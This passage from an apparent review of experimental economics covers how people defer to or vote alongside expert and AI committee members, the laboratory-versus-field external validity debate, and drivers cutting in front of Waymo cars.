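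Morton and Tyran (2014), in *Corruption in Committees*, ran an experiment much like this with human experts at the University of Copenhagen. Subjects stayed in the same group of three and tried to find which of two boxes held a prize. Each received a hint, and one member, the expert, received a more reliable one. Everyone earned 30 points if the majority chose the right box and lost 70 if it did not. After 30 rounds, the experimenters announced that from then on the expert might be biased. A biased expert had to vote for an assigned colour and earned points only when that colour won.

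Each row of the table shows one session and how often the two non-experts abstained in the last 15 rounds of each half.

| Accuracy of the expert's and the others' hints | Chance of bias in the second half | Abstained when the expert was unbiased | Abstained when the expert might be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 65% | 10% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% and 65% | 35% | 87% | 75% |
| 83% and 79% | 10% | 57% | 47% |
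| 83% and 79% | 35% | 26% | 18% |

The first two rows are closest to the committee with an AI. Nearly everyone left the decision to a much better expert, and a small risk of bias did not change that. A larger risk reduced abstention by 12 points, but people still abstained three-quarters of the time. At that level of risk, the group would have done better if everyone had voted.

Abstaining was less of a mistake than it seems. With a 35% chance of bias, the expert alone would be right 76% of the time, compared with 76.8% if all three voted. If just one non-expert had started voting, the group's chance of being right would have fallen to about 70.5%. Subjects could gain only by changing their behaviour together, and they had no way to talk.

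Abstaining does more harm in the last two rows. When the expert is right 83% of the time and the others 79%, a vote by all three is right 90% of the time, so everyone should vote. Yet non-experts abstained in 57% of cases in one session and 26% in the other, even when the expert was certainly unbiased. When all three had hints that were right 79% of the time, they abstained in only 7% of cases. Morton and Tyran attribute the difference to a norm of letting the expert decide. If people apply the same norm to machines, they may defer to an AI that is only slightly better than they are and lose the benefit of their own judgement.

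A little suspicion may therefore help groups choose correctly. In the third session, they did so 78% of the time when the expert was unbiased and 85% when there was a 10% chance of bias, although the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the change may also reflect practice rather than distrust, because the possibly biased expert always came second. Morton and Tyran's tests make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat every vote as independent even though the same people voted repeatedly in the same groups.

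These results don't show whether people would abstain as readily when the expert is an AI. They might trust it less than a human expert with the same record, or be more impressed by it. An experimenter could test this by repeating the 90% and 65% sessions with the expert labelled as a person in some groups and as an AI in others, keeping the expert's accuracy and the chance of bias the same. Any difference in abstention would then be an identity effect. The experimenter should also pay subjects to predict whether the other non-expert will vote, because even someone who trusts the AI completely has a good reason to vote if the other non-expert is going to.

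### Computers that vote by a known rule

In the jar experiment, Battaglini and colleagues used the computer's votes to control the election. They needed voters who would always support jar 1, and a program did this more reliably than a student would have. Other experimenters use computers to simplify a human voter's problem.

Hizen, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping on the bandwagon and off the Titanic*, studied turnout in elections that work like those for the American presidency. Voters belong to three groups, like states, and each group has a weight proportional to its size. Under a winner-take-all rule, the candidate with the most votes in a group gets its whole weight, while under a proportional rule the candidates split it according to their vote shares.

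A voter in such an election has to consider how likely they are to change their group's result and how likely the group is to change the overall result. The researchers therefore filled only one group with people, 168 students from Osaka University over eight sessions. Computers filled the other two groups and voted according to the theory. Students saw the probability that each computer voter would vote for either candidate or abstain. They earned 1,000 points if their candidate won, and chose the highest cost, from 0 to 200 points, at which they would still vote.

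Supporters of the candidate who was less popular in the human group generally voted less than predicted, sometimes far less, and supporters of the more popular one tended to vote more. In one election, each student had a 10% chance of being assigned to a candidate whom the computer groups favoured. Under the proportional rule, the students who supported that candidate were predicted to vote every time, but their turnout was about 20%. The overall pattern is the opposite of Levine and Palfrey's result, in which supporters of the less popular candidate voted more.

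Since students knew how the computers would vote, wrong guesses about the other two groups cannot explain these choices. The students could still have misjudged the others in their own group. A version with only one human voter would remove that uncertainty too.

The experiment does not measure how people feel about voting with machines, because computers always filled the other two groups. Students responded to being outnumbered in their own group but much less clearly to being outnumbered in the whole electorate. Hizen and colleagues point out that the screen showed support within the human group but not overall, which is probably the reason. Students may also have paid less attention to computer voters than they would have to people, and only a comparison with human voters could rule that out.

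### Machines as fellow members

*Social Rankings in Human-Computer Committees* (Bitan, Gal and colleagues, 2013) studied machine voters that had goals of their own. In the experiment, 335 people recruited online in the United States played a budget game and earned money according to their scores. Three players each submitted a ranking of education, defence, health and transport, and a voting rule combined these into the ranking that disagreed least with the votes. Each player also had an assigned true ranking, known to everyone. A player earned a point for each of the six pairs of categories that the final ranking put in the same order as the player's true ranking.

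Players could sometimes gain by misreporting what they wanted. In one version, the first player wanted education first, then defence, health and transport. If all three players voted truthfully, this player earned 4 points. By putting defence above education, the player could earn 5, with a final ranking that differed from their true one only in the order of those two.

Some people played with other people and some with one or two computer agents. One type of agent always voted truthfully. The other assumed that everyone would repeat their last vote and chose its best reply to those votes. The table shows average scores in that version for a person or an agent voting with two people.

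| Voter | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.56 | 3.69 | 1.28 |
| Agent that votes truthfully | 4.33 | 4.18 | 2.82 |
| Agent that gives its best reply | 4.87 | 4.04 | 2.78 |

People voted less truthfully as the five rounds went on, but their scores did not rise significantly. In the third position they earned less than half as much as the agent that voted truthfully. A voter in that position could not gain by lying if the other two voted truthfully, so voting strategically was likely to backfire. The agent that gave its best reply did well even though people rarely repeated their votes.

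An AI agent can therefore gain an advantage on a committee without being very sophisticated. Bitan and colleagues' experiment shows how well machines vote against people, but very little about how people respond to them. They do not say whether they told subjects which voters were computers, and they compare scores instead of how people voted with each kind of partner.

Hu and colleagues studied the response more directly by having people design a bridge with two AI teammates. Each of the three had one vote on the next change to the design, so the two AIs could outvote the human. People did not react very negatively to losing a vote if the team's choice turned out better than their own. But their self-confidence did not consistently reflect whether the team's choice had been better or worse, so they may have been poor judges of when to defer.

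A single AI that was often wrong made the team perform significantly worse. The earlier committee example suggests why. A majority vote among one person who is right 70% of the time and two AIs that are each right 90% of the time is correct in 93.6% of cases. If one of the AIs is right only half the time, the figure drops to 80%, and the good AI would do better alone. The person needs to know which AI to trust as well as how far to trust AIs in general.

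Committees usually talk before they vote, and in *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) an AI took part in both the discussion and the vote. Ten pairs of English teachers in China each formed a committee with an AI to rank three student essays. The members read the essays alone, presented their rankings, argued for up to 15 minutes and then voted. A trained model produced the AI's scores and picked out the sentences that supported them. A hidden operator listened to the teachers and chose which of the AI's prepared replies and questions to use.

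In nine of the ten groups, the final decision matched the AI's first ranking. In the tenth, the AI changed its ranking at the teachers' suggestion. Of the 11 teachers who initially disagreed with the AI, seven adopted its ranking.

The AI's influence on these committees is hard to separate from ordinary pressure to agree. In seven of the groups, one teacher had agreed with the AI from the start, so the other was outnumbered. Several of the teachers who changed their minds credited their colleague's arguments. One said that her colleague had not persuaded her, but that she began to doubt herself when she saw that the AI had reached the same ranking. To isolate the AI's influence, the researchers would have needed some committees with a third teacher in its place.

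The teachers thought the AI made the discussion fairer, partly because it did not defer to senior colleagues. They also found it rigid because it could not take up their arguments or follow the discussion as it developed. Eight of the 20 supported giving it an equal vote, and five strongly opposed this. Others wanted its vote to count for less, or wanted more experience with it first. One opponent feared that colleagues impressed by the AI's data would already follow its opinion, so giving it a vote as well would give it more power than a person.

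The teachers received the same gift card whether they deferred to the AI or overruled it. There was also no correct ranking to compare their ranking with. The study is useful for showing how an AI's opinion enters a discussion, but it cannot show whether people rely on an AI too much or too little.

### Choosing an algorithm to decide

People may also have to choose whether a machine should make a decision at all. In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) gave this choice to people whose own money was at stake. The participants, nearly all students, came from a subject pool at the University of Hamburg. They earned tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and a reasoning puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The experimenters then paired them up and told them somebody would redistribute the pair's tokens.

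Each member of the pair chose between a human and an algorithm. If they disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted. Under this rule nobody can gain by naming the option they like less, so the choices should reveal what people prefer.

The human was an uninvolved participant who received a fixed payment and was told to be fair. The algorithm used a survey in which 506 people in Britain and Germany said how they would divide the same kinds of earnings. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens from effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed would have let the first person keep them all, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of 76%.

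Participants chose the algorithm over the human 63% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected the opposite, because earlier research had found that people dislike leaving moral decisions to machines. They also expected more support for the algorithm when the human could be biased. To test this, they showed some pairs which of two paintings each member and the human preferred, since people tend to favour those who share even a trivial taste. Support for the algorithm barely changed, at 64%, whether the human shared the participant's taste or the other member's. But a taste in paintings is a weak source of bias, and participants may not have expected the human to act on it. People who fear prejudice against their sex or race might choose differently.

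Participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose the human. They may have hoped a person would respect what they had earned, but the researchers found no clear sign that participants worked out how they would fare under different ideas of fairness.

It is less clear that the majority preferred a machine. The algorithm drew on the opinions of several hundred people, while the human was one stranger who might have had unusual views, so participants may have chosen the algorithm because it seemed less risky. Chugunova and Luhan found no link between willingness to take risks and the choice of decision-maker, which is some evidence against this explanation. A better test would add a third option, a person who has to follow the same survey. If participants chose that person as often as the algorithm, their preference would be for the survey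 rather than the machine.

Participants were slightly happier with decisions made by humans, even after the researchers allowed for how the tokens had been divided. They reacted worst to decisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness, such as redistributing what someone had earned by effort but not what someone had won on a coin toss. The algorithm made separate random draws for luck, effort and talent, so 13% of its decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 3% of the humans'. An organisation that asks people to approve an algorithm may therefore win the vote and still face complaints about its decisions.

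### Language models as voters and delegates

None of these machines was much like a current AI agent. Bitan's agents followed fixed rules, the essay scorer needed a hidden person to hold a conversation, and the Hamburg algorithm drew its decisions from a survey. Evidence on how people vote for money alongside a modern language model is therefore limited. Such a model could explain its vote, answer objections and try to persuade other members, which might lead people to abstain more or less often.

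A language model might also vote on behalf of an absent member. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this case mathematically. Two people each decide how much to tell their own AI delegate about what they want, and telling it more takes effort. The less a person reveals, the more the delegate relies on its assumption about what people in general prefer. The group's decision is the average of the two delegates' positions.

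Suppose Alice wants 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, Bob wants 30, and their delegates default to 50 unless told otherwise. If Alice reveals enough to move her delegate halfway towards her own view, it will vote for 65. If Bob reveals nothing, his delegate will vote for 50, and the group will settle on the average, 57.5. Bob can bring this down to 52.5 by revealing as much as Alice does. If he wanted 75 instead, he could reveal nothing, because Alice's delegate would already pull the decision towards his view. People who disagree therefore reveal more than people who want similar things, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away.

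An experimenter could test this by assigning subjects ideal points, as Fiorina and Plott did, and charging them for each fact they give the delegate. In the model, people care only about the final decision and the effort of explaining themselves. Real subjects might also withhold information because they value their privacy, or might reveal too little because they overestimate how well the AI understands them.

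Researchers can also simulate an election with language models as the voters. This shows how the models vote and whether a voting rule works well for them, which is useful to anyone who plans to let AI agents vote. It does not measure how people respond to those agents, even if some of the models play humans, because no person has to decide whether to trust a machine with their own money. In the committee of two people and an AI, a simulation could confirm that the group does best when both people abstain, but measuring how often people abstain requires human subjects.

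## The argument over whether laboratory behaviour carries to the field

Anyone who uses these experiments to predict how people will treat AI agents at work or in shops has to assume that people behave outside the laboratory much as they do inside it. Economists have long argued about that assumption, mostly over how generous people are to one another.

External validity is the extent to which a causal finding holds for other people, treatments, outcomes and settings. This list comes from Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley, quoted in Levitt and List's *What Do Laboratory Experiments Tell Us About the Real World?* (2006). Suppose students in a dictator game give away more money when the experimenter can see their choices. That finding might hold in some of these respects but not others. A sceptic could ask whether shopkeepers would do the same (people), whether a neighbour's gaze works as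 well as a researcher's (treatments), whether observed people also give more of their time (outcomes), and whether the effect appears in a church (settings).

A laboratory finding could also carry over only in part. Suppose observation raises the average gift from $1 to $3 in the laboratory and from $4 to $5 in the church. The finding transfers qualitatively, because gifts rise in both places, but not quantitatively, because the effect is only half as large in the church. A church choosing between an open and a closed collection basket may need to know only the direction of the effect, but if it is counting on the open basket to pay for a new roof, it also needs to know the size.

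### The case for transfer

Smith used the word "parallelism" for the assumption that laboratory behaviour carries to the field. Levitt and List trace the word to the astronomer Harlow Shapley, who wrote that the same physical laws seem to hold everywhere.

The argument for parallelism in economics starts from the fact that laboratory subjects are real people with real incentives. A buyer who overpays in one of Smith's markets goes home with less money. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, note Plott's reasoning that laboratory markets are real markets, so principles that hold in them should hold in other markets too. They may not hold if something that affects behaviour differs between the two settings, so a critic who expects a different result in the field has to name that difference.

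Laboratory findings about markets have carried over well to the field. In 1962 Smith found that prices in his laboratory auctions soon came close to the competitive level, where supply equals demand. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, describe a later test in a real marketplace, where traders bargained face to face without an auctioneer. Prices again tended towards the competitive level.

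Critics may struggle to name in advance the factor that will make people behave differently in the field, because it may be one that nobody expected to matter. Stoop and colleagues built the incentives of a public goods game into recreational fishing and found little of the cooperation that is usual in the laboratory. Further experiments ruled out the type of participant and the move out of the laboratory as causes. The difference came from the task itself, although in theory changing the task should have had no effect.

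### Money and morals

The economists Steven Levitt and John List accepted the challenge of naming the factors. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, assume that a person choosing an action a gets utility

U(a, v, n, s) = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

W is the utility a person gets from the money an action brings, and M is the utility they gain or lose from the action's morality. The stakes v enter both terms, because a larger sum is worth more to the person who takes it and does more harm to the person who loses it. The norm n is how strongly society disapproves of the action, and the scrutiny s is how closely others are watching.

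A simple version for the dictator game, with an invented formula for the moral cost, shows what the model predicts. A dictator has v dollars and gives away a share x. Giving less than half costs the dictator m(½ − x)² in bad conscience, where m rises with the norm and with scrutiny. The dictator maximises

(1 − x)v − m(½ − x)²,

and the best choice is x = ½ − v/(2m).

| Situation | v | m | Share given away |
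|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, with the experimenter watching | $10 | 25 | 30% |
| Nobody watching, or a weaker norm | $10 | 12.5 | 10% |
| Higher stakes, same moral cost | $20 | 25 | 10% |
| Higher stakes, moral cost rises in proportion | $20 | 50 | 30% |

More scrutiny and stronger norms push people further from the choice that earns the most. The prediction about stakes is less firm, as the last two rows show. Levitt and List expect money to count for more as the stakes rise, but only because they think the money term usually grows faster than the moral one. When a choice has no moral side, M disappears and people maximise their earnings, so the model also explains why market experiments carry over well. The results also depend on who takes part, because people have different moral codes.

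Experimenters have tested each of these predictions. On the effect of scrutiny, Hoffman and colleagues found that 22 of 48 dictators gave away at least $3 of $10 under normal laboratory conditions. When even the experimenter could not learn who had given what, only 12 of 77 did. Levitt and List acknowledge that data from two other research groups cast doubt on this result. Elaborate secrecy may also lead subjects to think that the experimenter expects them to be selfish.

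Subjects bring norms to an experiment that the experimenter does not control. Henrich and colleagues ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale societies and got very different results. The Orma of Kenya gave generously in the public goods game, which reminded them of the harambee, a collection their households hold to build a school or a road. Wording can also bring norms into a game. In one prisoner's dilemma, the rate of defection changed sharply depending on whether the experimenters called it the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game.

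The evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes change how much people give. In one experiment, raising the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20%, while in another an increase from $10 to $40 made no visible difference.

Levitt and List add two differences between the laboratory and the field that their formula leaves out. The first is that people in the field have more options. Many people who share money in the dictator game would pay to avoid playing it, much as a pedestrian crosses the road to avoid a beggar. Dictators also give little when they can take money from the other player as well as give it. The second difference is time. When Gneezy and List gave some newly hired workers an unexpected gift, those workers put in more effort than the others for the first few hours, then the same amount.

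On this account, most laboratory games overstate how generous people are in anonymous markets with high stakes. They could also understate generosity in other settings, since someone acting in front of their children or dealing with a close friend has more reason to behave well than a laboratory participant among strangers.

### The sports-card dealers

List (2005), in *The Behavioralist Meets the Market*, tested whether the generosity seen in the laboratory also appears among people who trade for a living. He recruited dealers and customers at a sports-card show for a gift-exchange game, in which the buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses what quality to deliver. In one version, the costs and values roughly matched those of a real card.

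| Quality | Cost to the seller | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | $4 | $6 |
| 2 | $5 | $8 |
| 3 | $8 | $15 |
| 4 | $15 | $30 |
| 5 (highest) | $50 | $80 |

The lowest possible price was $5. If both players care only about money, the buyer offers $5, the seller delivers the lowest quality, and each earns $1. At a price of $65 and the highest quality, each would earn $15. But if a seller who receives $65 delivers the lowest quality, the seller earns $61 and the buyer loses $59.

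In the laboratory, the dealers gave better quality to buyers who offered more, just as students usually do. They still did so when they sold real cards for cash, face to face.

List then sent buyers onto the floor of the show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. The buyers offered $20 or $65 for a card of a certain quality. Small flaws greatly affect a card's value but are hard for an untrained customer to see, so a dealer could easily hand over a worse card. Afterwards, List had a professional company grade every card.

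List repeated the test with old tickets and ticket stubs, which no company graded until June 2003. The main grading company announced the new service that April, so he could compare dealers before the announcement, between the announcement and the launch, and after the launch.

| What the buyers bought | Did a higher price bring better quality from local dealers? | And from non-local dealers? |
|---|---|---|
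| Cards | Yes | No |
| Tickets before the announcement | No | No |
| Tickets between announcement and launch | Yes | No |
| Tickets after the launch | Yes | No |

Local dealers were likely to meet the same customers again. If they had rewarded a good price out of kindness, they should also have done so when nobody could check the tickets. They began only when customers would soon be able to check, which suggests that they were protecting their reputations. The dealers may also not have known how to judge a ticket before April, but a lack of published standards cannot be the whole explanation, because the link between price and quality appeared before the company published its grading criteria.

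### Camerer reads the data differently

Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at the California Institute of Technology, asked List for the data and drew a more favourable conclusion about the laboratory. According to Al-Ubaydli and List, he concentrated on the data from the laboratory and field conditions that matched most closely. Using different statistical tests, he found that some of the original differences were only marginally significant. He also pointed out that in some field conditions, dealers responded to a higher price more strongly than they had in the laboratory.

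Al-Ubaydli and List reply that Camerer left out hundreds of observations, and that most significant results would weaken if somebody dropped enough data and tried enough tests. They also say he ignored the most informative comparison, the tickets sold before the announcement, when neither kind of dealer rewarded a higher price. They are not surprised that local dealers responded strongly in the field, since a concern for reputation should produce that response.

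Their complaint about the missing data is fair. A smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect, so a weaker result in part of the data does not refute a result from all of it. Their objection to Camerer's choice of tests is less convincing. They show that he and the leading journals had rarely used two of the tests, but a rare test can still suit the data. They also declined to run the simulations that would have compared how well the tests detect a real effect. Showing that the link between price and quality was weaker among non-local dealers than in the laboratory requires comparing the two directly. Finding no clear link among those dealers is not enough, because a small or noisy sample could fit either a weaker link or an equally strong one.

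Part of the dispute is about which laboratory findings should hold in the field. A customer could have used the laboratory results to predict correctly that a higher offer gets a better card from a local dealer, but an economist would have wrongly concluded from them that dealers are kind to customers. Both sides accept that dealers delivered much lower quality for the same prices in the field than in the laboratory, so the laboratory results were a poor guide to the level of quality.

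In his wider reply, which Kessler and Vesterlund summarise, Camerer distinguishes two reasons for running an experiment. Someone with a policy in mind wants to forecast what will happen in a particular place, and so needs external validity. Someone looking for general principles has no particular place in mind, so whether the laboratory "generalises to the field" is irrelevant to them. Camerer adds that experimenters can change most of the features that Levitt and List object to, for example by raising the stakes, recruiting professionals or describing the task in realistic terms. The exception is observation, because the rules that protect research subjects usually require that they know about the study. He also claimed that there was no replicated case of an experiment closely matched to a field setting failing to predict the main features of behaviour there.

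Kessler and Vesterlund object that a general principle has to hold outside the experiment where it was found. A researcher looking for principles may not care about any one setting, but still expects them to apply in similar settings. Camerer's claim about matched experiments is also hard to test, because whenever a result fails to carry over, a defender can say the match was not close enough.

Al-Ubaydli and List offer several counterexamples. One is a dictator game that Winking and Mizer ran in two versions, meant to differ only in whether the subjects knew they were in an experiment. Subjects who knew gave substantial amounts, while all those who didn't know kept all the money.

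### Whether the field is a better guide

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, question the assumption that field data are more real. They write the outcome Y as a function of everything that affects it:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N).

In a gift-exchange experiment about work, Y is the worker's effort and X₁ is the wage. The other variables include the number of firms, whether the two sides will meet again, and the worker's character. The experiment measures how the wage affects effort while these other variables stay at particular levels. The effect will be the same size everywhere only if it does not depend on the other variables and each extra dollar changes effort by the same amount at every wage.

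If those conditions hold, a laboratory experiment measures the effect as well as a field experiment does. Otherwise, neither result necessarily applies to another setting. For example, if the laboratory experiment studied students and the field experiment studied card dealers, it isn't obvious which group is more like office workers.

Falk and Heckman favour the laboratory because it gives researchers control. When company records show that well-paid workers work harder, the reason may be that they are grateful, that good workers choose firms that pay well, or that they fear losing a good job. An experimenter can rule out the last two explanations by assigning workers to firms at random and having each worker and firm meet only once.

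They answer the other objections similarly. If stakes matter, experimenters can vary them, and subjects in one gift-exchange experiment still rewarded generosity when they could earn the equivalent of three months' income. Colleagues and neighbours watch what people do outside the laboratory too, and experimenters can vary how anonymous their subjects are. Field researchers also face the problem of who takes part, because some people refuse to join a trial or drop out of it.

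Kessler later supported this position with laboratory experiments on why gift exchange is more common in the laboratory than in the field. He found that gift exchange depended a good deal on how wealthy the firm was, how much the worker's effort was worth to it, and which actions the worker could choose. These features vary from one workplace to another and have little to do with whether a researcher is present.

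Al-Ubaydli and List reply that if a result holds only in settings very similar to the original, field experiments are more informative. A result from a fundraising campaign would then apply to other fundraising campaigns, while a result from a laboratory game would apply only to other artificial games. This is right for a charity that wants to copy a successful campaign. But it does not help someone interested in offices choose between results from students and results from card dealers, because both may come from settings very different from an office.

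Their argument about participation is harder to answer. Suppose half the population would volunteer for an experiment, and a treatment raises giving by $10 among those people and by $2 among the rest. An experimenter who randomly assigns the treatment among the volunteers can correctly measure an effect of $10 for them, but the average effect in the whole population is $6. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because it comes after people have decided to take part. A natural field experiment avoids it because people don't know they are in an experiment, so they cannot decline to take part.

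Volunteers for experiments differ from other people. Slonim and colleagues invited 892 economics students to a laboratory experiment and compared those who came with those who did not. Students with less money to spend, more free time, more intellectual curiosity and a habit of volunteering were overrepresented, by more than two to one on the main measures. It is less clear whether volunteers also respond differently to treatments. Al-Ubaydli and List say they have found little evidence that selection matters in their own field experiments with willing participants.

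More realistic experiments do not always give better predictions. List studied sellers in open-air markets who had agreed to keep their prices up, and measured how often they broke the agreement by selling for less. Sellers who did not know about the experiment cheated more than those who took part in realistic versions of it. The average in a plain laboratory game with neutral wording came closest to actual cheating. That may be a coincidence, because different influences can cancel out in an average. Among the 17 sellers whom List observed both with and without their knowledge, behaviour in the versions with a realistic context was the better predictor of actual cheating.

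### Whether generous players are generous people

Many researchers use games to measure how kind or trusting a person is. If the games do measure this, someone who shares money in the laboratory should also be more likely to help a stranger outside it.

Earlier studies had usually compared one game with one kind of behaviour. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) sorts 26 of them by result. Seven found a significant correlation, five found none, and 14 had mixed results. Even this modest record may be too favourable, because researchers are more likely to submit, and journals to publish, significant results.

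Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez therefore tested several games and kinds of behaviour on the same people, who came to a laboratory on three days in one week and received £30 in total. On the first day, they said how often they had done each of 20 helpful things, such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's bags. On the second, they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games once each, with £10 at stake for each player or pair. On the third, they did an unrelated task. As they left, they encountered one of five staged situations in which they could give money or help somebody.

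How people played in the games did not significantly explain what they did on the way out or what they said they had done in the past. The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), reaches the same conclusion and adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies.

Some of this failure may be due to the measurements. A single encounter is a rough guide to character, since even a generous person may be in a hurry or have no change. Each participant also faced only one of the five situations, so the researchers had fewer observations of each situation. But they used several games and a 20-item questionnaire partly to avoid depending on any one measure, and the questionnaire predicted field behaviour no better than the games did.

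Benz and Meier found a stronger connection between laboratory and field behaviour. They asked students at the University of Zurich to give to two social funds that the university also asked them to support outside the laboratory. Students who gave more in one setting tended to give more in the other. The laboratory request probably predicted behaviour better than an abstract game does because it closely resembled the real one. But students gave far more in the laboratory than their behaviour outside it would suggest. Even those who had never given to the funds before gave more than half of the money they received in the experiment, perhaps because it was the experimenter's money.

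A game that doesn't identify which people are generous can still measure what makes people give more. Suppose being watched adds $2 to everybody's gift, both in the laboratory and on the street. The effect of being watched is the same in both places, even if the people who give the most in the laboratory give the least on the street. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's result is therefore a serious problem for using a game as a personality test, but a smaller problem for comparing two randomly assigned groups. The researchers say they are not questioning laboratory experiments as a whole.

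### Direction without size

Kessler and Vesterlund think the two camps have been arguing about whether effects are the same size in the field as in the laboratory, which few experimenters claim. Most laboratory studies aim to show that one thing raises or lowers another. Kessler and Vesterlund see little disagreement about whether the direction of an effect carries over, since Levitt and List also think that qualitative findings are likely to generalise.

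The direction of an effect carries over to the field more easily than its size. In Falk and Heckman's notation, it requires only that the other differences between the laboratory and the field not reverse the way the outcome moves as X₁ increases. Kessler and Vesterlund's example is the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction and pays too much. In early experiments with students, public information about the item's value reduced the seller's revenue because it corrected the bidders who had been too optimistic. Oil executives may make this mistake less often than students, so the effect may be smaller among them, but there is no obvious reason why information should make them bid more recklessly.

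Auctions also provide a case where the field result reversed the laboratory result. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. In a sealed-bid auction, everyone submits a secret offer, and the highest bidder wins and pays that amount. Standard theory predicts that the two raise the same revenue, because in both a bidder must choose a price without learning anything about the other bids. Cox and colleagues found that sealed-bid auctions raised more in the laboratory, but Lucking-Reiley found that Dutch auctions raised more in the field.

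The price had fallen by between 0.75% and 2% of its starting level every second in the laboratory, but by about 5% a day in the field. Katok and Kwasnica then varied the speed of the price clock in a laboratory. Sealed-bid auctions raised more revenue than Dutch auctions when the clock was fast, but less when it was slow. Bidders may accept a higher price to end a slow auction because it is tedious and takes up their time.

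Kessler and Vesterlund count this in the laboratory's favour because the fault lay in the original design, which left out the effect of speed, and another laboratory experiment found the missing factor. They know of no case in which the differences under debate, such as scrutiny, reversed a result. But a seller who relied on the first experiments would still have chosen the wrong auction, and researchers identified the effect of speed only after the field result had contradicted those experiments.

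Their other example fits their claim less well. In an all-pay charity auction, every bidder pays their bid, whether they win or lose. Theory and laboratory experiments suggested that this raises more money than other methods, but field studies found that it raised less, because many potential donors stayed away. Suppose ten donors would pay $6 each in an all-pay auction and $4 each under another method. If everyone takes part, the all-pay auction raises $60 and the other method raises $40. If half the donors avoid the all-pay auction, it raises only $30. The laboratory subjects could not opt out, and such limits on people's options are one of the differences Levitt and List warned about.

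A treatment can also have effects in the field that a laboratory removes. Al-Ubaydli and List cite research by Dahl and DellaVigna on violent films. Laboratory studies had often found that such films make viewers more aggressive. But people who go to see one also spend a few hours in a cinema, where they have little chance to attack anybody. This second effect is larger, so a popular violent film reduces violence that evening. The laboratory finding may be correct, but anyone who relied on it alone would have predicted an increase.

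Laboratory experiments can also miss an effect that appears in the field. Rondeau and List found little evidence in the laboratory that people give more when they hear that a major donor has already contributed, but the same approach worked well in a campaign that reached 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada, an environmental charity. In earlier laboratory experiments by Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, a first contribution encouraged others to give only when they were unsure how valuable the cause was. This may explain the difference, since potential donors can infer from a large gift that somebody well informed thinks highly of a charity, but players who already know a game's payoffs learn nothing new from one.

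Whether the direction of an effect carries over to another setting can also depend on how the researcher describes the effect. List found that women faced discrimination in the sports-card market because dealers used sex as a clue to how much a customer would pay. Castillo and colleagues studied taxi fares in Lima and found that men got the worse deal, because they were willing to pay more for a ride. The finding about women therefore reversed, but in both markets sellers charged more to the group they expected to pay more. To use this broader finding to predict who will be charged more in a new market, a forecaster has to know which group sellers there expect to pay more, and an experiment in another market cannot show that.

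## How people treat AI agents outside the laboratory

The games with AI partners suggest that in everyday life people will take advantage of a machine they expect to cooperate, as American subjects did in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues. They also suggest that people will feel less bound by debts and promises when they deal with a machine. Self-driving cars provide evidence on the first prediction, and debt collection on the second.

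### Cutting in front of a self-driving car

Cutting in front of another car resembles the game of chicken. The driver who cuts in gains a place if the car behind gives way, and risks a crash if it does not. A car that always gives way is therefore easy to exploit.

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared how closely drivers cut in front of driverless and human-driven cars. They used recordings from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Sensors on Waymo's cars track the surrounding traffic, so the same recordings show people cutting in front of the Waymo car and in front of each other. The researchers searched 25,906 nine-second scenes from highways and main roads and measured the gap to the car behind at the moment a driver entered the lane.

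| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps from 5 m to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers typically left the Waymo car 2 metres less room than other cars, although they were going faster. Among cut-ins in front of cars travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the median gap was 7.51 m for the Waymo car and 9.25 m for the others. However, gaps under 5 m were less common in front of the Waymo car, when they should have been more common if drivers were cutting in as closely as a docile car would allow.

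Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. Drivers may be exploiting the car because they know it will not speed up to block them. Or they may have learned that it brakes reliably, so a shorter gap in front of it is no more dangerous than a longer one in front of a human driver.

The second explanation would require only a small difference in reaction time. A car travelling at 51.7 km/h covers 14.4 metres a second. If the driver who has just cut in brakes suddenly, the car behind uses up 1.4 metres of the gap for every tenth of a second it takes to react. Someone who believes that a Waymo car reacts 0.14 seconds sooner than a person can cut in 2 metres closer and expect the same risk.

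Cars cutting in were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, but only 3.8 km/h faster than a human driver. The researchers see this as a sign of exploitation, because it suggests to them that people expected the Waymo car to make room. But a faster car pulls away after cutting in. A difference of 6.9 km/h widens the gap by 1.9 metres a second, and a difference of 3.8 km/h widens it by 1.1 metres. Starting from the median gaps, the Waymo car would have as much room as the human driver after a little over two seconds. A driver who is pulling away needs less space to begin with, and the comparison at similar speeds did not adjust for this, because it matched only the speed of the car behind.

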